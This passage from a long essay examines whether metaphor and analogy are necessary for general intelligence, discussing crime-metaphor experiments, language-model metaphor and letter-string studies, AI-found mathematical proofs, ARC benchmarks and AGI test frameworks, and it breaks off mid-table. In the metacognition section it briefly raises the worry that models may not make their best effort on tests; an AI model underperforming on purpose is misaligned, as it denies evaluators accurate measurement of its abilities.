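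Later studies disagree. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphor still mattered when people chose from a list of solutions. Gerard Steen and colleagues then ran four experiments for *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, adding a version of the report that called crime neither a beast nor a virus, and versions without the other figurative phrases. The metaphor made no difference, though people favoured enforcement more after reading any version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, answered that public opinion on crime had shifted, and that the metaphors still had an effect once they took this into account. Such a shift can hide an effect. For example, if people come to see street patrols as prevention, a scoring scheme that counts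 patrols as punishment will misclassify their answers. But an effect that depends on such details is weak evidence that metaphor structures thought in general.

### Talk or thought?

Critics of Lakoff and Johnson object that most of their evidence consists of phrases, and people can keep using a phrase after they stop making the comparison that produced it. People blind from birth say "I see what you mean" without drawing on any experience of sight. "See" may have a second meaning, "understand", which speakers learn like any other.

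The crime experiments do not fully answer this objection, because they suggest that a metaphor can sway an opinion but not that people need one to have an opinion. Such experiments also can't easily test whether people need metaphor, because it is hard to write about crime without it. Even the report without the key word said that crime was "ravaging" the city.

The blogger thinks people produce metaphors by using the mental machinery for one thing to deal with another, and by being in some sense aware that they are doing so, if only because the two things feel alike. By this standard, a fluent figure of speech does not prove that a person or a machine is thinking metaphorically.

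### How language models interpret metaphors

In an early study, *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) asked GPT-4 to interpret metaphors that were unlikely to be in its training data, including some they translated from Serbian poetry. Human judges, who did not know that an AI was involved, rated GPT-4's interpretations above those of college students. This shows that GPT-4 could explain unfamiliar metaphors, though judges may also have rewarded polished prose.

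Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They gave seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of sentences from five collections and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies that she remembers everything. They then had another language model reword the metaphorical sentences literally. If metaphors were the difficulty, the models should have done better on the reworded pairs. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, did worse:

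| Collection | Right answers, metaphorical | Right answers, reworded | Edits between the sentences, before and after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 → 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 → 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 → 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 → 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 → 36 |

The last column gives the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. In four of the collections, most pairs came from swapping a metaphorical phrase for a literal one, so the sentences shared most of their words. Rewording reduced the overlap, and the scores fell. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect the models more than metaphor does, and that the models' supposed ability to understand metaphors comes from surface features, examples in the prompt and knowledge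 of language.

The evidence suggests that the models rely on overlap, but it doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. Meta4XNLI, the only collection of naturally written pairs, had by far the least overlap, yet Qwen did better on it than on two of the others. Some of the rewording was also faulty. For example, "She was Chanel's muse" became "She worked as a model", which doesn't imply that she was a muse. Qwen correctly answered that it doesn't, but was marked wrong. The researchers also limited each answer to five tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for the models to reason in writing. Today's leading models are much stronger than these seven, so the scores are a minimum for what current systems can do.

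### Interpreting a metaphor and reasoning by one

Someone can understand "a mind is a steel trap" by recalling what the phrase usually means, but reasoning by metaphor means using one thing to reach a conclusion about another. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite earlier research in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they pictured it as flowing water or as a crowd. Suppose a student pictures current as a crowd and a resistor as a gate. A second gate beside the first lets more people through, so she correctly concludes that a second resistor beside the first lets more current through, even if she didn't know this beforehand.

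Neither language-model study tests this. Repeating the Addison experiment with a model would not be enough, because the model might recommend more police just because people who call crime a beast often recommend that. A better test would describe an invented machine in detail, say that an unfamiliar organisation works like it, and ask questions about the organisation that can be answered only by using the comparison. The model could not have learned the answers from its training text, and asking the same questions without the comparison would show how many it could guess.

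### Mathematics as a test of necessity

Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez extended the theory to mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They argued that people understand arithmetic through collecting objects, building things, measuring with a stick and moving along a path. Adding, for example, is putting two collections together. More advanced ideas combine these metaphors. If numbers are points on a line, multiplying by −1 rotates the line half a turn around zero, so that 3 lands on −3. The imaginary number i gives −1 when multiplied by itself, so multiplying by i twice must be a half turn, and multiplying by it once a quarter turn. A quarter turn moves 1 off the line to i, so numbers that include i are points on a plane.

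This may describe how people learn mathematics, but the definitions don't require it. A mathematician can define i by the rule i × i = −1 without mentioning turning. It is harder to say whether anyone could discover important mathematics without such pictures. AI systems without bodies discovered important mathematics in 2026, so a discoverer does not need bodily experience of its own. Whether it needs metaphor depends on what those systems did to make their discoveries.

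### Points one unit apart

The clearest account of an AI-made proof concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1. Erdős saw that a longer distance can give each point more neighbours. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. At distance √1105 it has 32. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance becomes 1 turns all of these into unit distances. The number per point keeps growing with the grid, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points has many more unit distances than this, or more exactly that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs at distance 1 stays below n<sup>1+ε</sup> once n is large enough.

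An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. The grid then becomes a number system with its own primes and rules of factorisation.
2. Replace it with a larger number system in which each number has f different images in the plane.
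3. Keep only numbers whose images all lie within a fixed distance of some centre, and plot one image of each.
4. Find many numbers in the system whose images all have length 1. Adding one of them to a plotted number moves its image by exactly one unit. If all of the number's images were at least one unit inside the limit in step 3, the result is another plotted point.
5. Let f grow. The number of points is at most A<sup>f</sup> and the number of pairs is at least about B<sup>f</sup>, where B is larger than A.

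If A were 100 and B were 110, the number of pairs would be about n<sup>1.02</sup>. The actual exponent is much closer to 1, about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup> in the simplified version, but any fixed excess over 1 refutes the conjecture.

Most of the ingredients already existed. Mathematicians had built infinite "towers" of such number systems in the 1960s and later used them to design codes and pack spheres. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid. Will Sawin explains that people missed it because plotting ever more numbers from any one system gives the same bound as the grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using different number systems but found the idea of letting f grow "very scary".

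Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the model's proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try a sequence of ever larger number systems. Gowers guesses that this list is much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, which used several surprising ideas. If he is right, the model did not need a great imaginative leap, though it did need to persist with an approach that experts thought hopeless.

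The proof applies methods from number theory to geometry, which resembles metaphor because it uses one thing to understand another. But a metaphor fits only partly, as when we describe an argument as a journey, while the match between grid points and complex numbers is exact for everything the proof uses. The two are also both mathematical objects, so the proof is closer to analogy, just as a chess network compares positions only with other positions.

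The model's written reasoning contains metaphors. In it, the enormous size of certain number systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and number fields "deserve a closer look", as if an idea were an object to inspect. The critics' objection to Lakoff and Johnson is stronger here, because the model learned such phrases from people and may use them without making any comparison.

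### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The location of these zeros controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which is one form of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the central step turns a sum that is hard to control into a sum over a different family, whose terms mathematicians already knew to cancel on average. The method moves from one part of number theory to another.

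Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis in November, found with the company's model Claude. The proof builds on a analogy between whole numbers and polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite set, which mathematicians have used for about a century. Primes correspond to polynomials that cannot be factorised, and the polynomial version of the Riemann hypothesis had been proved by the 1940s.

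Sergei Stepanov later proved that version by counting roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. If every solution of some equation is a root of that polynomial repeated ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so this part of the analogy fails.

Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work to an analogous case for whole numbers. Claude then proposed replacing the repeats with a very long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. If his account is right, the broad analogy came from people, and Claude found a substitute for the part that did not carry over. This goes beyond copying a correspondence from a textbook, but it is still analogy between two kinds of mathematics.

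Mathematicians are only beginning to understand the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it as millions of lines of computer-checkable code, without an explanatory paper. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Holtz has since published a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), but it leaves one of the necessary bounds to other work.

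In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves and doubts that it needed a new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the analysis automatically. The unit distance case gives the comparison some support. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who commented on that case, saw the model run quickly through many ideas before settling on the one that worked. But unlike a chess program, which has a list of legal moves to search, the model was not given a list of promising analogies.

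### Was metaphor involved?

The finished proofs work without metaphor, but the models may still have used it to find them. A proof records why a theorem is true, not how anyone found it, and human mathematicians also remove their pictures and guesses before publishing. One possible explanation of these results is that mathematics does not need metaphor at all. If the models turned out to lack metaphor, they would be much stronger evidence against its necessity than chess programs are, because they are much broader.

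Alternatively, the models may have absorbed the metaphors from human writing. Mathematicians speak of fields, towers and lifts, and if bodily experience helped people form these concepts, a model that learns them benefits from that experience. Lakoff and Núñez could then be right about where mathematics came from, even though a machine can do it without a body. Melanie Matchett Wood, who also commented on the unit distance proof, notes that the literature contained closely related ideas that the model's paper did not properly cite, so the model may owe much to human work. Researchers could test this explanation by training a system on axioms alone, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero without human games. None of the proofs described here came from such a system.

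The ideas that mathematicians have identified in the proofs are best described as analogies within mathematics. Xie's survey of 38 groups of OpenAI's results from October supports this, since one recurring pattern is the use of an established method in a new setting. For example, one proof applies a 2009 theorem about the limits of simple circuits to a question about whole numbers. Xie chose famous problems and relied on AI readings of the papers, so the survey does not show how common the pattern is. It also does not rule out metaphor, because a model might start from a loose resemblance to something outside mathematics and then replace it with an exact correspondence.

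In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must give people insight as well as certainty. By that standard, metaphor could still be necessary for mathematics, because people may need it to understand a result. The tasks of an AGI in the breadth sense would include teaching, so it would need to produce comparisons that help its students, but it might not need them for its own discoveries.

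Published evidence is not enough to decide between these explanations, but evidence from inside a model would help. Sahin and colleagues found that the same parts of a language model handled outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. Researchers could similarly look for the parts a model uses to reason about physical paths and containers, disable them, and check whether its mathematics gets worse while its other abilities stay the same.

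## Analogy puzzles as tests of general intelligence

The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 seem to rest on analogies within mathematics, which would be very significant if Douglas Hofstadter's theory of the mind is right. Hofstadter, who wrongly forecast that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, argued in a 2001 essay that analogy is the core of cognition. He held that every concept is a bundle of analogies and that thinking means moving from one bundle to another. For example, a child first uses "mother" for one woman, then for other children's mothers and for a cat with kittens, and later understands "mother tongue".

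If Hofstadter is right, a machine that makes analogies as freely as people do has the main ingredient of general intelligence. It might still lack others, such as the memory to retain an analogy long enough to use it.

Hofstadter long doubted that language models understood anything. In The Economist in 2022, he reported that GPT-3 gave a date for the second time someone transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. In an interview a year later, he said that progress in AI was undermining his most basic beliefs about the mind, and that machines might soon far surpass people. Other researchers have tried to measure how well machines draw analogies, rather than rely on one expert's impression.

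### How an analogy works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out an influential theory of analogy, called structure mapping, in 1983. One of her examples compares the solar system with an atom, as physicists pictured it in the early twentieth century. The thinker pairs the Sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The thinker ignores properties of single objects, such as the Sun's yellow color, but can carry over relations between objects. For example, the Sun attracts the planets and is much heavier than they are, and the planets revolve around it.

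The Sun is also hotter than the planets, but people don't carry this relation over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to a preference for relations that are connected to each other. The Sun's attraction and greater mass help explain why the planets revolve, while its heat explains nothing else in the comparison. A student who knows only that a nucleus is heavy and attracts electrons can therefore use the analogy to infer that the electrons revolve around it.

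### Letter strings

Hofstadter preferred to study analogy with tiny puzzles. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Several rules fit the example:

| Rule that turns abc into abd | Answer for ijk |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | ijl |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd |
| Replace every c with d | ijk |
| Replace the whole string with abd | abd |

Most people answer ijl, because they describe the letters by their roles. They have to adapt those roles for other strings. For iijjkk, people usually treat each pair as a single letter and answer iijjll. In xyz, the last letter has no successor. One elegant solution treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the beginning and moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward, which gives wyz.

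Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that solves such puzzles and sometimes even finds wyz. It can do nothing else, so skill with letter strings is not sufficient for general intelligence. This does not refute Hofstadter's broader claim, because that claim concerned analogies on any subject and Copycat's programmers had supplied all its concepts, such as "successor" and "last".

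The alphabet appears in its usual order many times in language models' training data. To test whether models can solve analogy puzzles without relying on that order, researchers give them a shuffled alphabet. Several studies use one that begins xylkwbfztnjrq.

If xyl becomes xyk, what does tnj become? In this reordered alphabet, k comes right after l, so the rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after j is r, so the answer is tnr. A solver that mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would say tnk. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so xyl becomes xyw and tnj becomes tnq.

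### The dispute over the shuffled alphabet

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 university students on letter-string puzzles that use the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 solved more of them, and the types of puzzle that were hard for the students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too. It also did well on puzzles that move from letters to words. In one, if pqr becomes pqs, then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged without any training on such problems.

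Critics suspected that GPT-3 was imitating puzzles in its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested it on puzzles with two-place steps and the shuffled alphabet. Its accuracy fell sharply on everything except deleting a repeated letter, while people still did well. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported a similar contrast with several invented alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) lists the average accuracy in Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string experiments as 75.3% for 136 people, 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for the newer GPT-4.

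In reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) argued that the models could draw the analogy but could not count along the list. GPT-4 solved only 21.7% of the shuffled puzzles by itself, while a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. Nobody told it what to program, and it used the code only to look up the position of each letter. When the researchers told the same version not to run code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%.

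It is less clear whether trouble with counting explains all the failures. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. Both results can be right, because naming the next letter takes less counting than measuring a distance. But then trouble with counting explains the failures on two-place puzzles better than those on one-place puzzles, where a solver needs only the next letter.

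Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them the shuffled puzzles from the reply:

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

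People had averaged 51.5% on the two-place puzzles. The models' training data may have included this alphabet, which had been public for three years. Some models' scores also varied widely between types of puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the two-place puzzles in which the solver must replace a letter that breaks the sequence, which suggests that it relies more on separate skills than on a general understanding of the alphabet's new order.

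### Chollet's grids

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a very simple invented example, a row of blue, red and green cells becomes a single red cell, and a row of red, yellow and orange becomes a single yellow cell. The rule is to keep the middle colour, so a row of blue, green and grey becomes a single green cell. This is analogy in Gentner's sense, because the colours change while the relation stays the same.

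Chollet designed the puzzles around his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the faster learner is more intelligent, even though they are equally skilled. Deep Blue would score badly on this measure despite its skill, because its programmers supplied most of what it knew about chess. ARC therefore uses a different rule for each puzzle, offers only a few examples, and assumes little beyond what small children understand about objects, numbers and shapes.

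Chollet suggested in 2019 that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of examples. He added that he might be wrong, especially if unintelligent shortcuts also worked on ARC, just as the AI pioneer Allen Newell had been wrong to hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 had done very well on ARC, he wrote that passing the test was not the same as achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He thought AGI would have arrived once nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

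### Three versions

The organisation ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs contests on the puzzles and has released two further versions. The latest scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Version | Task | Early score | Highest score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | 54% (best entry in the 2024 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 24% (best entry in the 2025 contest) | 95.8% |
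| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | 0.5% (best model at launch in March) | 100% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 holds or shares all three records. On the original puzzles, an early version of o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort in 2024, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The contest rules limit computing power, and ARC Prize reports that the best entry of 2025 cost $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%.

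ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid and a set of permitted actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Scoring compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the median for the people who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

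The score depends heavily on the program that connects the model to the game. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best result was 62.7%. When the connecting program also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it reached 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13% to 95% without changing the model.

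High scores no longer require expensive closed models either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes contest entries that used an open model without internet access and scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Chollet's worry about shortcuts was justified, at least for the models of 2025. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's research group gave models 480 ARC-style puzzles, each built around one simple concept such as "inside" or "above", and asked them to state the rule they had found as well as the answer.

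The models received the colours as numbers, and some of their rules depended on those numbers. In one puzzle the intended rule was to keep the middle colour, but Claude Sonnet 4 in effect chose the colour with the second-smallest number. Both rules give the same answer for every invented row above if the colours have their usual numbers (blue 1, red 2, green 3, yellow 4, grey 5 and orange 7). They give different answers for a row of red, blue and green, because the middle colour is blue but red has the second-smallest number.

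Given text input and programming tools, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, while people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The researchers could not classify another 19% of the people's rules, so the human figure could be as high as 26%. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, and might have found the same shortcuts if they had seen numbers.

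Another experiment avoids these problems by comparing a model with itself. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle's intended rule unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, so part of its skill depended on how the puzzles are usually written.

Accuracy can also understate how often a model identifies the intended rule. When o3 was given the puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid for 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%.

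Someone who understands a rule should be able to use it in several ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) therefore asked five newer models to use each ARC-AGI-1 rule in five ways: write a program for it, recognise examples that break it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. The models produced the right grid for 63–89% of the puzzles but completed all five tasks for only 21–58%. On 50 new puzzles, they completed all five for only 1–8%. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five independent tasks will complete all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison. Even so, models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave an answer on another task that was inconsistent with that program. GPT-5.4, which was nearly perfect on shuffled letter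 strings, completed all five tasks for 47% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though at a lower effort setting.

Unintended rules are a problem because they tend to fail when the situation changes, as Fagot's baboons did when the experimenters reduced the number of icons. An unintended rule that never failed would serve as well as a human one, since AGI in the breadth sense can work by any means.

### Was each new test fair?

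Each time a system beat a version of the test, ARC Prize declined to call the system an AGI and turned to something harder. This was consistent with Chollet's criterion for AGI, which was that people could no longer find tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. By that criterion, a tester should respond to a pass by looking for another such task, because finding one refutes a claim to generality, while failing to find one only makes the claim more plausible. ARC Prize was not moving the goalposts, since it had not promised that a pass would be sufficient, and it says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

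In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that solving grid puzzles is not sufficient for learning an unfamiliar game. This seemed to support the move from grids to games. But GPT-5.6 learned the public games well when Zeng and colleagues gave it a program that provided a better way to record and test its ideas. GPT-5.6 is therefore a counterexample to the sufficiency of grid puzzles only when it works without that program.

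In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a cheaper counterexample, a small network trained only on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half. It solved 44% of a public set on which people average 64%, but it cannot do anything else. A respectable score is therefore not sufficient for generality. However, Chollet's 2019 suggestion was about programs that match people, and this network does not match them.

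High scores have also become weaker evidence of general intelligence, because so many systems now achieve them. ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-1 results for 37 models dated between June and November 2026, and 35 of them scored above 64%. Unless all 35 are generally intelligent, a system can score that high without general intelligence.

Astra's efficiency does not prove that it has general intelligence either. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can, and Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people did. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for prior experience, and Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn.

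ARC Prize is considering two subjects for its next tests: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and open-ended innovation. These tests would depart from Chollet's criterion that tasks be easy for ordinary people. Most people are generally intelligent but could not design a better AI system. A machine that failed such a test might be as general as they are, so ARC Prize would need a new argument for treating the failure as evidence against general intelligence.

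## Two published AGI tests that include these abilities

ARC Prize tests how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles and games, whatever mental abilities it uses. Other researchers start from a list of abilities that an AGI should have. Such a list can make an ability necessary by definition.

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud first used "AGI" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for a book that described AGI as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". The book's definition requires some metacognition, while Gubrud's requires it only if the work can't be done without it.

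### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Legg also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

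Metacognition therefore has its own entry, which covers monitoring, control, and a system's knowledge of its own abilities and habits. Theory of mind comes under social cognition, along with reading social cues and social skills such as negotiation. Analogy is one of five kinds of reasoning. Metaphor has no entry, so a system that could not use it would lose marks only if this hurt its performance on something else, such as reading comprehension.

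For each faculty, testers would give the same new tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the share of adults the system outperforms in each faculty. The result would be ten scores, with no overall average.

The DeepMind researchers hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They have theoretical reasons for this empirical claim, for example that a system that cannot plan would struggle with long tasks. But they say the link between the faculties and real-world performance still needs evidence, and that some aspects of human cognition may well be irrelevant to machines. They are more confident that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. That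 follows from their definition, even if the weakness never affects the system's work.

The researchers treat a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness. But half of all people are below the median in metacognition, and they can do most of what other people do. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share is higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it is less than half. So being above the median in every faculty isn't necessary for ordinary human general intelligence. Some lower level might be necessary, but the framework doesn't specify one.

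### The search for tests

Several faculties lacked good tests, so Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. The announcement, also called *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, invited tests of metacognition, social cognition, learning, attention and executive functions.

One prize for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its creators, describes some games in which the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

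Haiku described its error correctly but did not act on it. In DeepMind's terms, this looks like metacognitive monitoring without metacognitive control. But Turn Bench is meant to measure executive functions, and the DeepMind researchers note that some psychologists count metacognitive control as an executive function. A poor score on the game therefore does not show which faculty is weak, although the framework calls for tests that isolate each one.

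The blogger also entered the metacognition contest, and suggests measuring confidence through bets instead of asking the model for a number. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one loses $3, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% sure. A tester can infer the confidence the model acts on by changing the penalty and seeing when it starts to decline. This assumes the model tries to win as much as possible and is indifferent to risk. The blogger worries that models may not always make their best effort.

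*Prajna-Bench* (2026), another entry in the metacognition contest, tested seven models on 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with a score of 0.58, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.53. The leaderboard has no human scores, so it does not show whether either model is weak by DeepMind's standard.

Neither entry provides the missing evidence about real-world performance. The Turn Bench blogger points out that decades of research link human test scores to success at work, but there is little comparable research on language models.

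### A test with points

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, assigns points to each ability in ten domains, each worth 10 points. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of mental abilities based on a century of test results.

The two tests treat the abilities very differently:

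| Ability | Google DeepMind's framework | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | One of ten faculties | No entry, but avoiding false recall is worth 4 points |
| Theory of mind | Part of social cognition | 2 points, under on-the-spot reasoning |
| Analogy | Part of reasoning | No entry, but finding rules from examples is worth 4 points |
| Metaphor | No entry | No entry |

One sample question for theory of mind is whether Mary, who takes a can of Pringles to a supermarket cashier, is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. A system can answer such questions correctly and still lack much of what people mean by theory of mind, as Llama-3.1-8B did. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that solving their examples is not the same as having the ability.

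Earning the points for avoiding false recall does not strictly require metacognition either. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. A system might avoid inventing an answer by noticing that it remembers no such campaign, which would be metacognition, or by knowing where Napoleon fought.

A system that was perfect except for having no theory of mind would score 98%. In practice it might score slightly lower, because the test counts some social abilities elsewhere, such as empathy under common sense and recognising emotions in faces under vision.

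### How the scoring rule decides what is necessary

*A Definition of AGI* requires a score of 100%, so every ability on its list is necessary, including theory of mind. If the pass mark were 95%, a system could pass if it lacked theory of mind (98%) or the ability to avoid false recall (96%), but not if it lacked both (94%). Every AGI would then need at least one of these two abilities, but neither would be necessary.

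Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a test in which no single task is necessary. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the test has ten very different tasks and that they would take success at any eight as strong evidence of generality.

An ordinary average also lets a system make up for a complete failure in one domain with strength in the others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general a system is, and proposes a family of stricter averages:

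((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) ÷ n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores, and p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. For scores of 100 and 25, the three means are 62.5, 50 and 40.

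The 2025 results for GPT-5 show how much the choice matters. Newer models are much stronger, so these scores serve only as an example:

| Domain | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
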